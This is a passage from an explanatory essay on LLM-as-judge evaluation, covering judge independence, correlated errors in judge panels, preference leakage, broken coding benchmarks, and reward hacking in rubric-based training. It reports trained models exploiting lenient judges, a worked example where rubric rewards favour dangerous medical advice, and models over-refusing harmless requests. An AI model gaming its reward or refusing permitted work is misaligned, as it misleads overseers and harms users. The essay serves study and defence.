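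Most of the judge's errors were lenient, which Santos and colleagues consider better for a ranking than strict errors. Leniency is harmless only if all the models benefit equally. The fifth-placed model scored 8.83, 0.23 points more than Sabiá-4. If Sabiá-4 wrongly passed about 2.3 percent more criteria on its own answers than on the others', its score would rise by about that much relative to theirs. Nothing in the paper shows that this happened, but a validation study of this size could easily have missed it. In a stronger study, teachers would write their own criteria from the official answers, then grade a few hundred of Sabiá-4's answers and as many from the models closest to it in score.

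### Who employs the author

Having experts write the criteria doesn't make a test independent if the company whose models are being tested controls the rest of it. Physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, but OpenAI built the benchmark, and the standard grader is its model GPT-4.1. OpenAI may have made all its choices fairly, but outsiders can't check most of them.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers cannot credibly evaluate their own products, just as companies cannot audit their own accounts and drug firms cannot approve their own drugs. Even if a developer's criteria were excellent, the public would have no good way to know. The paper proposes that independent experts set the standards and grade a sample. Engineers would then adjust an AI judge, without changing the standards, until it reproduces the experts' grades.

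One study tested an expert-guided judge on the sources that chatbots cite when they answer questions about the news. In identifying problematic sources, the judge's agreement with the experts was 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, had to devise their own scales from a short description of the task and reached 0.03 and 0.30.

This is weaker evidence for expertise than it seems. The experts had decided that commercial, informal and state-controlled sources counted as problematic, and only the first judge was given that rule. Its builders had also refined it repeatedly against expert grades, while the agents were given none. The comparison shows that a judge can't infer a standard it hasn't been given, but not that the standard is right, and Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that another equally qualified panel might have set a different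 one. They work with Forum AI, which builds evaluations of this kind, so they have an interest in the conclusion that developers need outside evaluators. They keep their test questions secret so that developers can't train on them, which is sensible but makes their work harder to check.

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, doubt that moving the test to another organisation is enough. They argue that current measurements aren't external to what they measure, because evaluators work in the same industry as developers and under the same competitive pressures. One of their examples is the Hubble Space Telescope, whose main mirror was the wrong shape by just over two microns. The contractor's miscalibrated instruments had shown the shape to be correct, and there was no effective independent cross-check. They recommend periodic independent reviews of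 the tests themselves, several evaluators with different incentives, and expiry dates for benchmarks that nobody has revalidated.

The usual reply is that outside bodies often lack the access and expertise to do this well. Supporters of independence largely concede that expertise is lacking. Goldfarb and colleagues write that regulators rarely know enough about a field to design the criteria, and Gasser and colleagues conclude that existing institutions can't yet examine their own instruments in the way the paper proposes. Even a company that gives outsiders access, as Anthropic did with METR, can keep much of their evidence out of the published report.

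The force of the reply depends on what the outsiders are testing. The hospital can question a public chatbot without the developer's permission, and its doctors know more about head injuries than the developer's engineers do. An outside body studying how a company's internal agents behave, however, sees only the records the company chooses to show it. Developers also tend to know more about how their models fail. They could contribute known failures while outside experts decide what counts as a failure, word the criteria and set the pass mark. But a developer might offer only failures it has already fixed, so the experts would need to question the system themselves to find others.

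## Whether judges from other model families supply the missing independence

An outside body that writes its own criteria will usually still need a language model to apply them, because people can't read every answer. An alternative is to keep the existing criteria and change the model that applies them. The hospital could replace a judge from the chatbot's family with one from another company, or ask judges from several companies and take the majority verdict. This is easy to do, and nobody has to settle who should write the rubric. But it helps only if the new judges' mistakes differ from the chatbot's and from one another's.

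### The case for a panel

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) replaced GPT-4, then the usual AI judge, with a panel of three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The judges decided whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer, and people graded the same answers. On one set of questions, agreement with people was 0.76 for the panel and 0.63 for GPT-4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The panel also cost less than a seventh as much. On another set, each model graded its own answers higher than the other judges did, and pooling the verdicts reduced this effect.

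Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its agreement from 0.63 to 0.73, so much of its shortfall came from its prompt. Haiku alone did almost as well as the panel, and slightly better on one of the three sets of questions. The researchers worked at Cohere, which made Command R and employed the human graders.

### What a majority vote can gain

Suppose three judges each give the wrong verdict on 20 percent of answers. The majority is wrong when at least two of them are wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is

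$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

If three judges each err on 20 percent of answers, and always on the same ones, their majority vote is also wrong 20 percent of the time. If their errors coincide on half the answers and are independent on the other half, the majority is wrong 15.2 percent of the time.

| Pattern of errors | Majority wrong | All three wrong | Share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong |
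|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10.4% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Half and half | 15.2% | 10.4% | 13.7% |
| Identical | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

In the half-and-half case, the vote still removes about a quarter of the errors. But a unanimous verdict is about nine times as likely to be wrong as it would be with independent judges, so an evaluator who treats unanimity as near-proof would be badly misled.

A panel can also do worse than its best member. Suppose one judge errs 10 percent of the time, while the other two err 20 percent of the time and always make the same errors. Those two outvote the better judge whenever they disagree with it, so the panel errs 20 percent of the time.

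### How many votes a panel is worth

Statisticians can convert a panel of *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent votes. If *ρ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the formula is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families. In the main test, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the most common label counted as correct. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to about 2.6.

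On three datasets, the panel was right 72.0, 77.7 and 88.7 percent of the time, while the best single judge was right 71.8, 84.2 and 91.2 percent of the time. More complex ways of combining the verdicts recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

This is a less serious problem than it sounds, because Kohli needed the human labels to identify the best judge. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on the first dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second, so an evaluator without labels could easily have picked the wrong one. People also disagreed about many of these sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

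Kohli reconciles the result with the earlier one by saying that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge. But in their tables, the panel also scores slightly ahead of its best member on two of the three question sets. Verga and colleagues gave their judges a reference answer to compare with, which may have removed many of the mistakes that models share.

Other evidence suggests that diversity helps a little. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Adding a judge from a new family therefore helps more than giving an existing judge a new prompt. The 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat each individual judge.

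Which judges are on a panel matters more than how many there are. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth about two votes. They then looked for better panels of five and seven, starting from the most accurate judges. Replacing at most two accurate but redundant judges with less accurate ones that made different mistakes raised their measure of diversity by 25 to 56 percent and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. However, finding those replacements required human labels.

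Without labels, a panel of models may reject the right answer even when some of its members give it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models answered legal questions rather than judging answers. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

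### Measuring how alike two models are

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so a useful measure of similarity has to discount that agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised one for multiple-choice questions, called CAPA. The calculation starts with how often the two models would choose the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities:

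$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

Here *N* is the number of questions, and the inner sum runs over the options *o* for a question *x*. Next comes the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. If every question has *k* options and unrelated models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong ones,

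$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{k-1}$$

CAPA is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two models are each right on 80 percent of four-option questions and always put all their probability on one option. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If they actually choose the same option 80 percent of the time, CAPA is 0.147/0.347, or about 0.42. A value of 0 would mean they agree no more than unrelated models would. Unlike CAPA, an older measure called error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement.

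Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare nine judges with 39 models on 8,707 difficult questions. Each judge then marked the models' free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. The average correlation between the scores a judge gave the models and its similarity to them was 0.84. This is partly because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67 percent of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had been more accurate on the multiple-choice versions, at 51 percent compared with 41 percent.

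Goel and colleagues call this "affinity bias", but shared gaps in knowledge could produce it without any partiality. The study is also correlational, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without changing its abilities.

They also found that, across 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they compared models only with those of similar accuracy from other developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in a larger collection of models. On one leaderboard, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing. That rate was about 2 percentage points higher when the models had the same developer, and it rose by about 5 points with each standard deviation increase in either model's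 accuracy.

### Current judges

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) suggests that the problem persists in much newer models. In the study, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which answer was better in 400 pairs. They were right about 92 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which made the three worth 1.4 independent votes. That correlation is slightly higher than the 0.5 in the half-and-half case above.

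If two judges each err on 8 percent of pairs and their errors are independent, both will err on about 0.6 percent. With a correlation of 0.56, both err on about 4.8 percent, so when one errs, the other does too about 60 percent of the time. Differences in difficulty between pairs didn't seem to explain the correlation, at least when the researchers used weaker judges' errors to measure difficulty. Using judges from different companies did little to reduce it. Among the six frontier judges in the study, errors had an average correlation of 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

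Weaker judges make more independent errors, but adding them does not reliably make a panel more accurate. The errors of the study's small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.20, but each model was wrong about a third of the time, so two of them would err together on roughly 16 percent of pairs. Adding five of them to the six frontier judges raised the panel from the equivalent of 1.9 independent votes to 3.8. The larger panel was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for a panel of GPT, Claude and Grok. On a set of safety comparisons, the larger panel did better, with 71.3 percent right compared with 68.0 percent for the three-model panel.

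Shared errors can also make a small difference between two chatbots look established when each judge's grade is counted as a separate observation, so that ten judges grading 100 pairs yield 1,000 observations. In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, this method gave a statistically significant difference in 79 percent of samples, while counting each pair once gave one in 52 percent.

### Shared origins under different names

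The company that built a judge is a poor guide to the judge's independence because developers often train models on text from other companies' models. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a judge grades a "student", a model trained on answers written by the judge or a related model. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers, did the same with a Qwen model, and had the teacher models judge the students against each other in pairs.

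Suppose a student wins 60 percent of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40 percent when the rival's teacher judges. The first figure is 20 percent above the average of the two, which is 50 percent. The leakage score is the average of this excess for the two students. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score varied with how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers.

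| Relation of the judge to the writer of the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same company and series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same company, older series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

A model's family name can therefore mislead in both directions. A Mistral model and GPT-4o come from different companies, but the link between them was much stronger than the link through an older OpenAI judge. Hiding names wouldn't help, since the judges couldn't reliably recognise their students' answers. The answers still carried traces of the teacher, because a small trained classifier could tell the three students apart 82 percent of the time. Removing the teacher's style roughly halved the leakage score for GPT and Gemini. Leakage was weakest on mathematics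 and stronger on subjective questions, where a vague criterion also gives a judge the most discretion.

Because one student's win is the other's loss, a single biased judge can produce a high leakage score for a pair. Both pairs with strong leakage included Gemini, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had almost none. Gemini may have been the main source of the bias, or GPT-4o and Llama may have such similar preferences that each rated the other's student as highly as its own. In that case, a panel of those two would add little independence.

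Outsiders often can't trace these links. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. An evaluator who chose one to check the other would have believed the judge was independent.

### Dietz's conditions for reliable scores

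Researchers who evaluate search engines met this problem early, because search engines now use language models both to rank results and to grade the rankings. Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, sets out four conditions under which AI judges give reliable scores:

1. The judge is independent of the system it scores, which means that they don't share a model family, prompts or training signals.
2. The judge answers narrow questions that people can inspect, instead of giving one overall verdict.
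3. The evaluation uses material from people that a model couldn't have guessed from the request alone.
4. People keep checking the judge against fresh human judgments of current systems.

An experiment in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) supports requiring judges to be independent of the systems they grade. The researchers used the AI judge Umbrela to reorder the results of existing search systems, and human graders confirmed that the results improved. But when Umbrela also scored the reordered results, it disagreed with people about which system was better in 18 percent of pairs, more than twice as often as before.

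Dietz and colleagues consider reserving one model family for evaluation but warn that its training text may still overlap with that of the systems it grades. They prefer a majority vote that leaves out any judge known to be related to the system being scored. The remaining judges can still share errors with one another and with the system. Judges can also become less independent as developers build them into their systems, which is one reason for the repeated human checks.

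Changing the judge addresses only the first condition. The second and third concern the criteria, and fixing those from outside does much to meet both. *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* recommends that experts decide which pieces of information an answer must contain, while a model only matches them to the text. It describes models as very reliable at this matching, but this overstates their reliability, since one judge in Zhang's physics study reported banned words that weren't there. Still, a gap in knowledge that the judge shares with the model it grades is less likely to affect matching.

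The third condition is hard to meet. If any capable model would write the same rubric as the doctor after reading the daughter's question, the rubric may still be correct, but it adds little that the judge didn't already have. The line about same-day assessment adds something because the chatbot missed it. Dietz acknowledges that people find it increasingly hard to supply such material.

### What other judges can add to the doctor's rubric

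If the hospital keeps the doctor's rubric and uses three judges from other companies, the panel should reduce favouritism. If a related judge stayed on the panel and passed "keep an eye on him for a few days" out of partiality, the others would outvote it. The committee of five model families did reduce GPT-5's advantage on its own code. The panel would help less if all three judges had the same gap in their knowledge of warfarin and head injuries. A reference answer attached to the rubric line would then probably help more than a fourth judge.

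If the rubric lacks the line about same-day assessment, no panel following it can correct the score. Even three judges with perfectly independent errors would all give the answer full marks, because that is the correct score under the rubric. A judge without a rubric could in principle notice the omission, but only if its own criteria include the head injury. A much better judge may not make up for weaker criteria either, since on RubricBench's difficult pairs GPT-4o-mini did better with the human rubric than Gemini 3 Pro did with its own.

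Disagreement among diverse judges can also help the doctor choose which answers to review. In Kohli's first dataset, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong. The majority was wrong on about 280 items altogether, so a person who reviewed every split verdict would have seen around 90 percent of the panel's errors. That person would have had to read 681 items, though the judges would presumably split less often on clearer questions. Reviewing split verdicts misses the errors that every judge made, so the doctor also needs to read a sample of the answers that the whole panel passed.

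## What happens when fixed criteria are wrong or are trained against

Judges on a panel can share mistakes because each has to interpret the answer. A program that checks whether an answer meets a criterion gives the same verdict whichever company built the generator, which rules out favouritism. But it does not protect against a wrong criterion, and training a model against a flawed criterion makes the flaw matter more.

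### What a test or a proof settles

A unit test checks only whether code gives the expected result for a chosen input. A function meant to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers could return 5 for every pair and still pass a test on 15 and 20. More tests would expose the error, but someone has to choose their inputs, and the tests would still cover only those inputs.

A proof checker, such as the one built into the programming language Lean, can verify a claim about infinitely many cases at once. A mathematician writes the claim in a formal language, and the checker confirms that every step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. But the checker doesn't check that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of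 two primes. If someone formalises it and forgets to require that the two numbers be prime, a model can prove the result in one line, and the checker will correctly accept the proof.

### Two audits of a coding benchmark

Experts can get specifications wrong even when they try hard. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in 2024, has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads the description of a problem and edits the code without seeing the tests. One set of tests then checks whether the edit solves the problem, and another checks whether the rest of the software still works. To build the benchmark, software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three experts on each, and removed those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

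Many flaws survived that review, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. The rate for the whole benchmark may differ, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, and an unfair test is one reason for failing. The audit found flaws in about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16 percent. The 362 unaudited problems probably contain fewer tests that are too strict, since o3 could usually pass them, but they could easily contain more that are too lenient.

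In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests, for example, imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features missing from the description. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also cover two others that the original programmer repaired at the same time.

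If nobody could solve those 82 problems from their descriptions, the highest score a model could reach without relying on memory would be about 84 percent. The best models had reached 80.9 percent, partly from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them needed a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly require, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. The tests were hidden from the model during the run, but the original solutions were public and were in its training data.

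OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken, or 27.4 percent of the public tasks. Engineers reviewed the same flagged tasks, five to a task, and found 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI's estimate of about 30 percent is therefore a share of all the public tasks, but it excludes any flaws the filter missed.

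The agents and the engineers differed most over lenient tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers considered this the main flaw in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 percent for the agent review. Lenient tests give a model undeserved credit, so an evaluator shouldn't rely on AI reviewers alone to find them.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. A model with that score passed about 587 tasks. Even if those included all 482 tasks that the engineers had not found broken, at least 105 were broken. On those, the model may have written incomplete fixes that lenient tests accepted, or guessed or remembered unstated requirements.

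Others had reached similar conclusions. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that an audit of the whole benchmark found 15 to 24 percent of cases unsolvable. Without the lenient tests, OpenAI's two counts come to roughly 23 and 25 percent, close to the top of that range. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its coding agent index in mid-June.

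Executable checks make such errors easier to prove. Anyone can run the test that imports "get_annotation", see it fail on a correct fix, and point to the line responsible. When a judge wrongly grades a medical answer, there is no comparable evidence of the error.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Flawed criteria distort model rankings, and when developers use those criteria in training, the flaws can also change the model. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) used rubric scores directly as rewards, and the method has since become common for tasks with no single correct answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) describes the usual procedure.

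The generator writes several answers to the same question, and an AI judge decides which criteria each one meets. A formula combines the verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

This is the weighted average the doctor used for her four lines, where *g* is the judge's verdict, except that criteria describing faults have negative weights. An answer earns the points for those criteria by avoiding the faults.

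The training procedure then compares each answer's reward with those of the other answers to the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where *μ* is the group's average reward and *σ* its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and answers with a negative *A* less likely. The procedure repeats this for thousands of questions, so even a small unearned advantage can accumulate.

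Suppose a developer trains the chatbot on the doctor's rubric without the line about same-day assessment. The chatbot gives two kinds of answer about the father on warfarin, both of which warn against ibuprofen. One kind tells him to see a doctor today and leaves the choice of painkiller to the doctor. The other suggests paracetamol and tells his daughter to watch him for a few days.

| | See a doctor today | Watch him at home |
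|---|---|---|
| Warns against ibuprofen (weight 3) | Met | Met |
| Names a safer painkiller (weight 1) | Failed | Met |
| Uses plain language (weight 1) | Met | Met |
| Reward | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Score if the rubric also had same-day assessment (weight 5) | 0.90 | 0.50 |

If the chatbot writes safe and dangerous answers in equal numbers, the average reward is 0.90 and the standard deviation 0.10. The safe answers get an *A* of −1 and the dangerous ones +1, so training favours the dangerous advice. If the dangerous answers' share then grows from 50 to 90 percent, the average reward rises from 0.90 to 0.98, while the average score under the complete rubric falls from 0.70 to 0.54. This happens even though the judge makes no mistakes. An answer that named a painkiller and sent the father to a doctor would also earn 1.00, so training with this rubric would not favour it over the dangerous one.

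### Measuring the damage

Reward hacking during rubric training can happen because the judge misapplies the criteria or because the criteria omit something important. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments to separate these two causes. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the results with the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

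Before training, GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, agreed with the panel on 82.9 percent of the medical criteria, which a developer might have accepted as adequate validation. As training continued, its scores rose sharply while the panel's levelled off. At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had just started to credit. In medicine, the share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected rose from 39 percent early in training to 65 percent by the end. In science, it rose from 63 to 75 percent. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the share stayed between 15 and 28 percent and showed no upward trend.

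The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but both judges made similar kinds. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied a required statement without stating it, or covered the right topic without making the required point. Accepting "keep an eye on him" as medical assessment is an error of the last kind. A more precise criterion might prevent some of these errors, but Mahmoud and colleagues found them under both judges throughout training.

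Using a stronger judge didn't solve the problem of omitted criteria. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without a rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers had improved mainly in completeness and on criteria that reward mentioning something, but they had become less factually correct, concise and relevant. The judges without a rubric were also AI models whose preferences nobody can inspect, though a loss of factual correctness is hard to dismiss as a difference in taste. The evidence linking the decline to criteria that reward mentioning something is only correlational.

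Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't need an outside judge. They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt, collected its answers, and measured how likely the same model was to write those answers without seeing the rubric. Under the weaker judge, this measure peaked at about the same time as the panel's scores, while the training judge's scores kept rising. A developer can use it to decide when to stop training, but it relies on the same rubric and so can't reveal criteria missing from it.

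It is difficult to work out which of a judge's biases a model is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a judge known biases so they can see when the model starts to exploit them. They also test whether an AI agent can detect this from the training logs. Real judges have several biases at once, so detection is probably harder outside the laboratory.

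### Rewarding different criteria at each step

If a criterion never changes, a model can learn one easy trick and be rewarded for it every time. For example, if many rubrics ask for a "well-organized" answer, a model might open all its answers with a bulleted summary. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make such tricks less rewarding by ignoring a random 30 or 50 percent of each rubric's criteria at each training step. They ignored the same criteria for all answers to a question so that the answers' rewards stayed comparable.

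One study trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the models' answers to questions from other datasets. Using Claude throughout training would have cost about 20 times as much. The medical test used physicians' rubrics from a difficult part of HealthBench. With ordinary training, Claude's score for the largest model peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72 percent. A judge that was consistently too strict or too lenient couldn't produce that pattern, but a judge whose errors changed as the model trained could.

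The table shows Claude's scores for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Criteria ignored at each step | Medical: peak | Medical: average late in training | Science: peak | Science: average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30 percent | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50 percent | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Ignoring some criteria reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. On science questions, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak when the full rubric was used and 16.4 points when half the criteria were left out at each step. The benefit was less consistent for smaller models. In the medical test, the smallest model did no better with half the criteria removed than with the full rubric.

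This method never rewords or adds criteria, so if the rubric lacks same-day assessment, every random subset lacks it too. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Mahmoud and colleagues compared a frozen rubric with one that people or models updated during training, so their results don't show which would work better. The argument for updating is that some failures appear only as the generator changes. A doctor who read new answers every few hundred training steps could notice the shift towards watching the father at home and add the missing criterion. If a model made the updates instead, it might write the generator's mistakes into the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair rubrics before training, but that cannot catch a failure nobody has thought of.

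### Why a validated judge stops being valid

Developers can exploit a judge without training on its scores. Dietz describes a feedback loop in search engines. Researchers first test a judge on existing systems and find that it agrees with people. Developers then build the judge into new systems, for instance to reorder search results or filter training data. People confirm that the new systems are better. But the original validation covered only systems that didn't use the judge, so it doesn't show that the judge can grade the new ones.

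Filtering the chatbot's answers can make them safer even when the evaluation fails. Suppose 20 of 100 answers about head injuries are dangerous. The judge passes all 80 safe answers and 2 of the dangerous ones, so it is right 98 percent of the time and its overestimation rate is 10 percent. If the developer shows patients only the answers that pass, the share that are dangerous falls from 20 percent to 2.4 percent (2 of 82).

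If the same judge then evaluates the filtered chatbot and repeats its verdicts, it gives the chatbot a perfect score. The judge's accuracy barely changes, at 98 percent, but its overestimation rate rises to 100 percent because the only dangerous answers left are those it can't detect. Suppose a rival chatbot has no filter and gives dangerous advice only 1 percent of the time. If the judge again misses a tenth of the dangerous answers, the rival scores 99.1 percent and ranks below the filtered chatbot, even though the filtered chatbot gives dangerous advice more than twice as often.

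*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a plain-language account of the same argument, compares this with defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results from BM25, an old keyword-ranking method. BM25 would get a perfect score, but that wouldn't show it was a perfect search engine.

Changing the judge or its prompt offers limited protection, because developers can build the same changes into their systems. Dietz argues for repeated human checks because developers can't embed human judgment as a reusable component in the same way. This is slightly overstated, since a developer can train a model to predict doctors' verdicts from past examples and use that model as a component. Human graders can also reward a confident tone instead of good advice. The protection comes mainly from new judgments that nobody has had a chance to train on.

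Whether freezing the criteria helps depends on how developers use them. A rubric frozen during training gives the generator a fixed target, and any loophole stays open until training stops. But when developers use the criteria for measurement, freezing them makes a decline visible. Yang and colleagues could see the score peak and fall because they kept the test questions, rubrics and stronger judge the same. If they had rewritten the rubric every 20 steps, a falling score might have meant only that the new criteria were harder.

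The hospital could therefore let the developer revise its training rubric and keep a separate test fixed. It could also keep that test secret and publish only a hash. But hidden criteria gradually lose their value if the developer submits many versions of the chatbot and keeps the one with the best score. They also help only if they cover what the training rubric missed. The hospital can fill such gaps by adding new questions and criteria at intervals, and it can still compare scores over time if it keeps some of the old questions.

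### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic and UC Berkeley combined many of these safeguards in a study of whether AI agents can make other models safer, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods and tested them on small models from other developers. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. Every method had to train its target model in about 30 minutes on a single processor.

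Chen and colleagues chose the ten failures the agents would work on, including deception, flattery of the user's beliefs, and giving in to disguised harmful requests. They chose these because researchers had studied them widely and deployed models might plausibly show them. They also chose the benchmarks, inspecting about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand for each. Where several models were suitable, they picked the one with the most room to improve, so the gains don't show what the same methods would do for a typical model.

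Each failure had three to five benchmarks that the agents tried to improve on. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

The agents' target was the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closed half the gap on two benchmarks and did nothing on a third, its geometric mean would be zero, although its ordinary average would be 33 percent. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by exploiting one easy benchmark. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

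Separate experiments showed why several benchmarks were necessary. When agents tried to improve on only one test of resistance to hidden instructions, their best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that test. On two related benchmarks they hadn't worked on, it widened the gap by 11.9 percent on one and closed 2.0 percent on the other. Using a single benchmark for harmful requests, such as HarmBench, also encouraged models to refuse too much. Methods that failed a check for refusing harmless requests closed 80.1 percent of the gap on HarmBench, compared with 28.6 percent for methods that passed. The check worked because people had anticipated excessive refusal and guarded against it in advance.

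The program applied the fixed check on general ability correctly, but the check was too loose to show that the trained models had kept that ability. It rejected a method only if the trained model's whole confidence interval fell below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a model could lose about 11 points and still pass. All ten winning methods lowered the score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

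For each failure, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The operating system blocked them from reading its data, and their instructions didn't mention it. The separation was still incomplete. For power-seeking, the hidden benchmark consisted of other games from a collection the agents were already working on. Most of the hidden benchmarks came from published research, so Claude may have seen some of them in training.

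The last check was Petri, a tool in which one model invents situations and converses with the target to provoke bad behaviour. A judge then scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10 against a rubric for that failure. Models trained with the winning methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length. The researchers used hidden-benchmark scores to choose which of the leading methods to audit, so Petri was the only test that had not influenced the choice.

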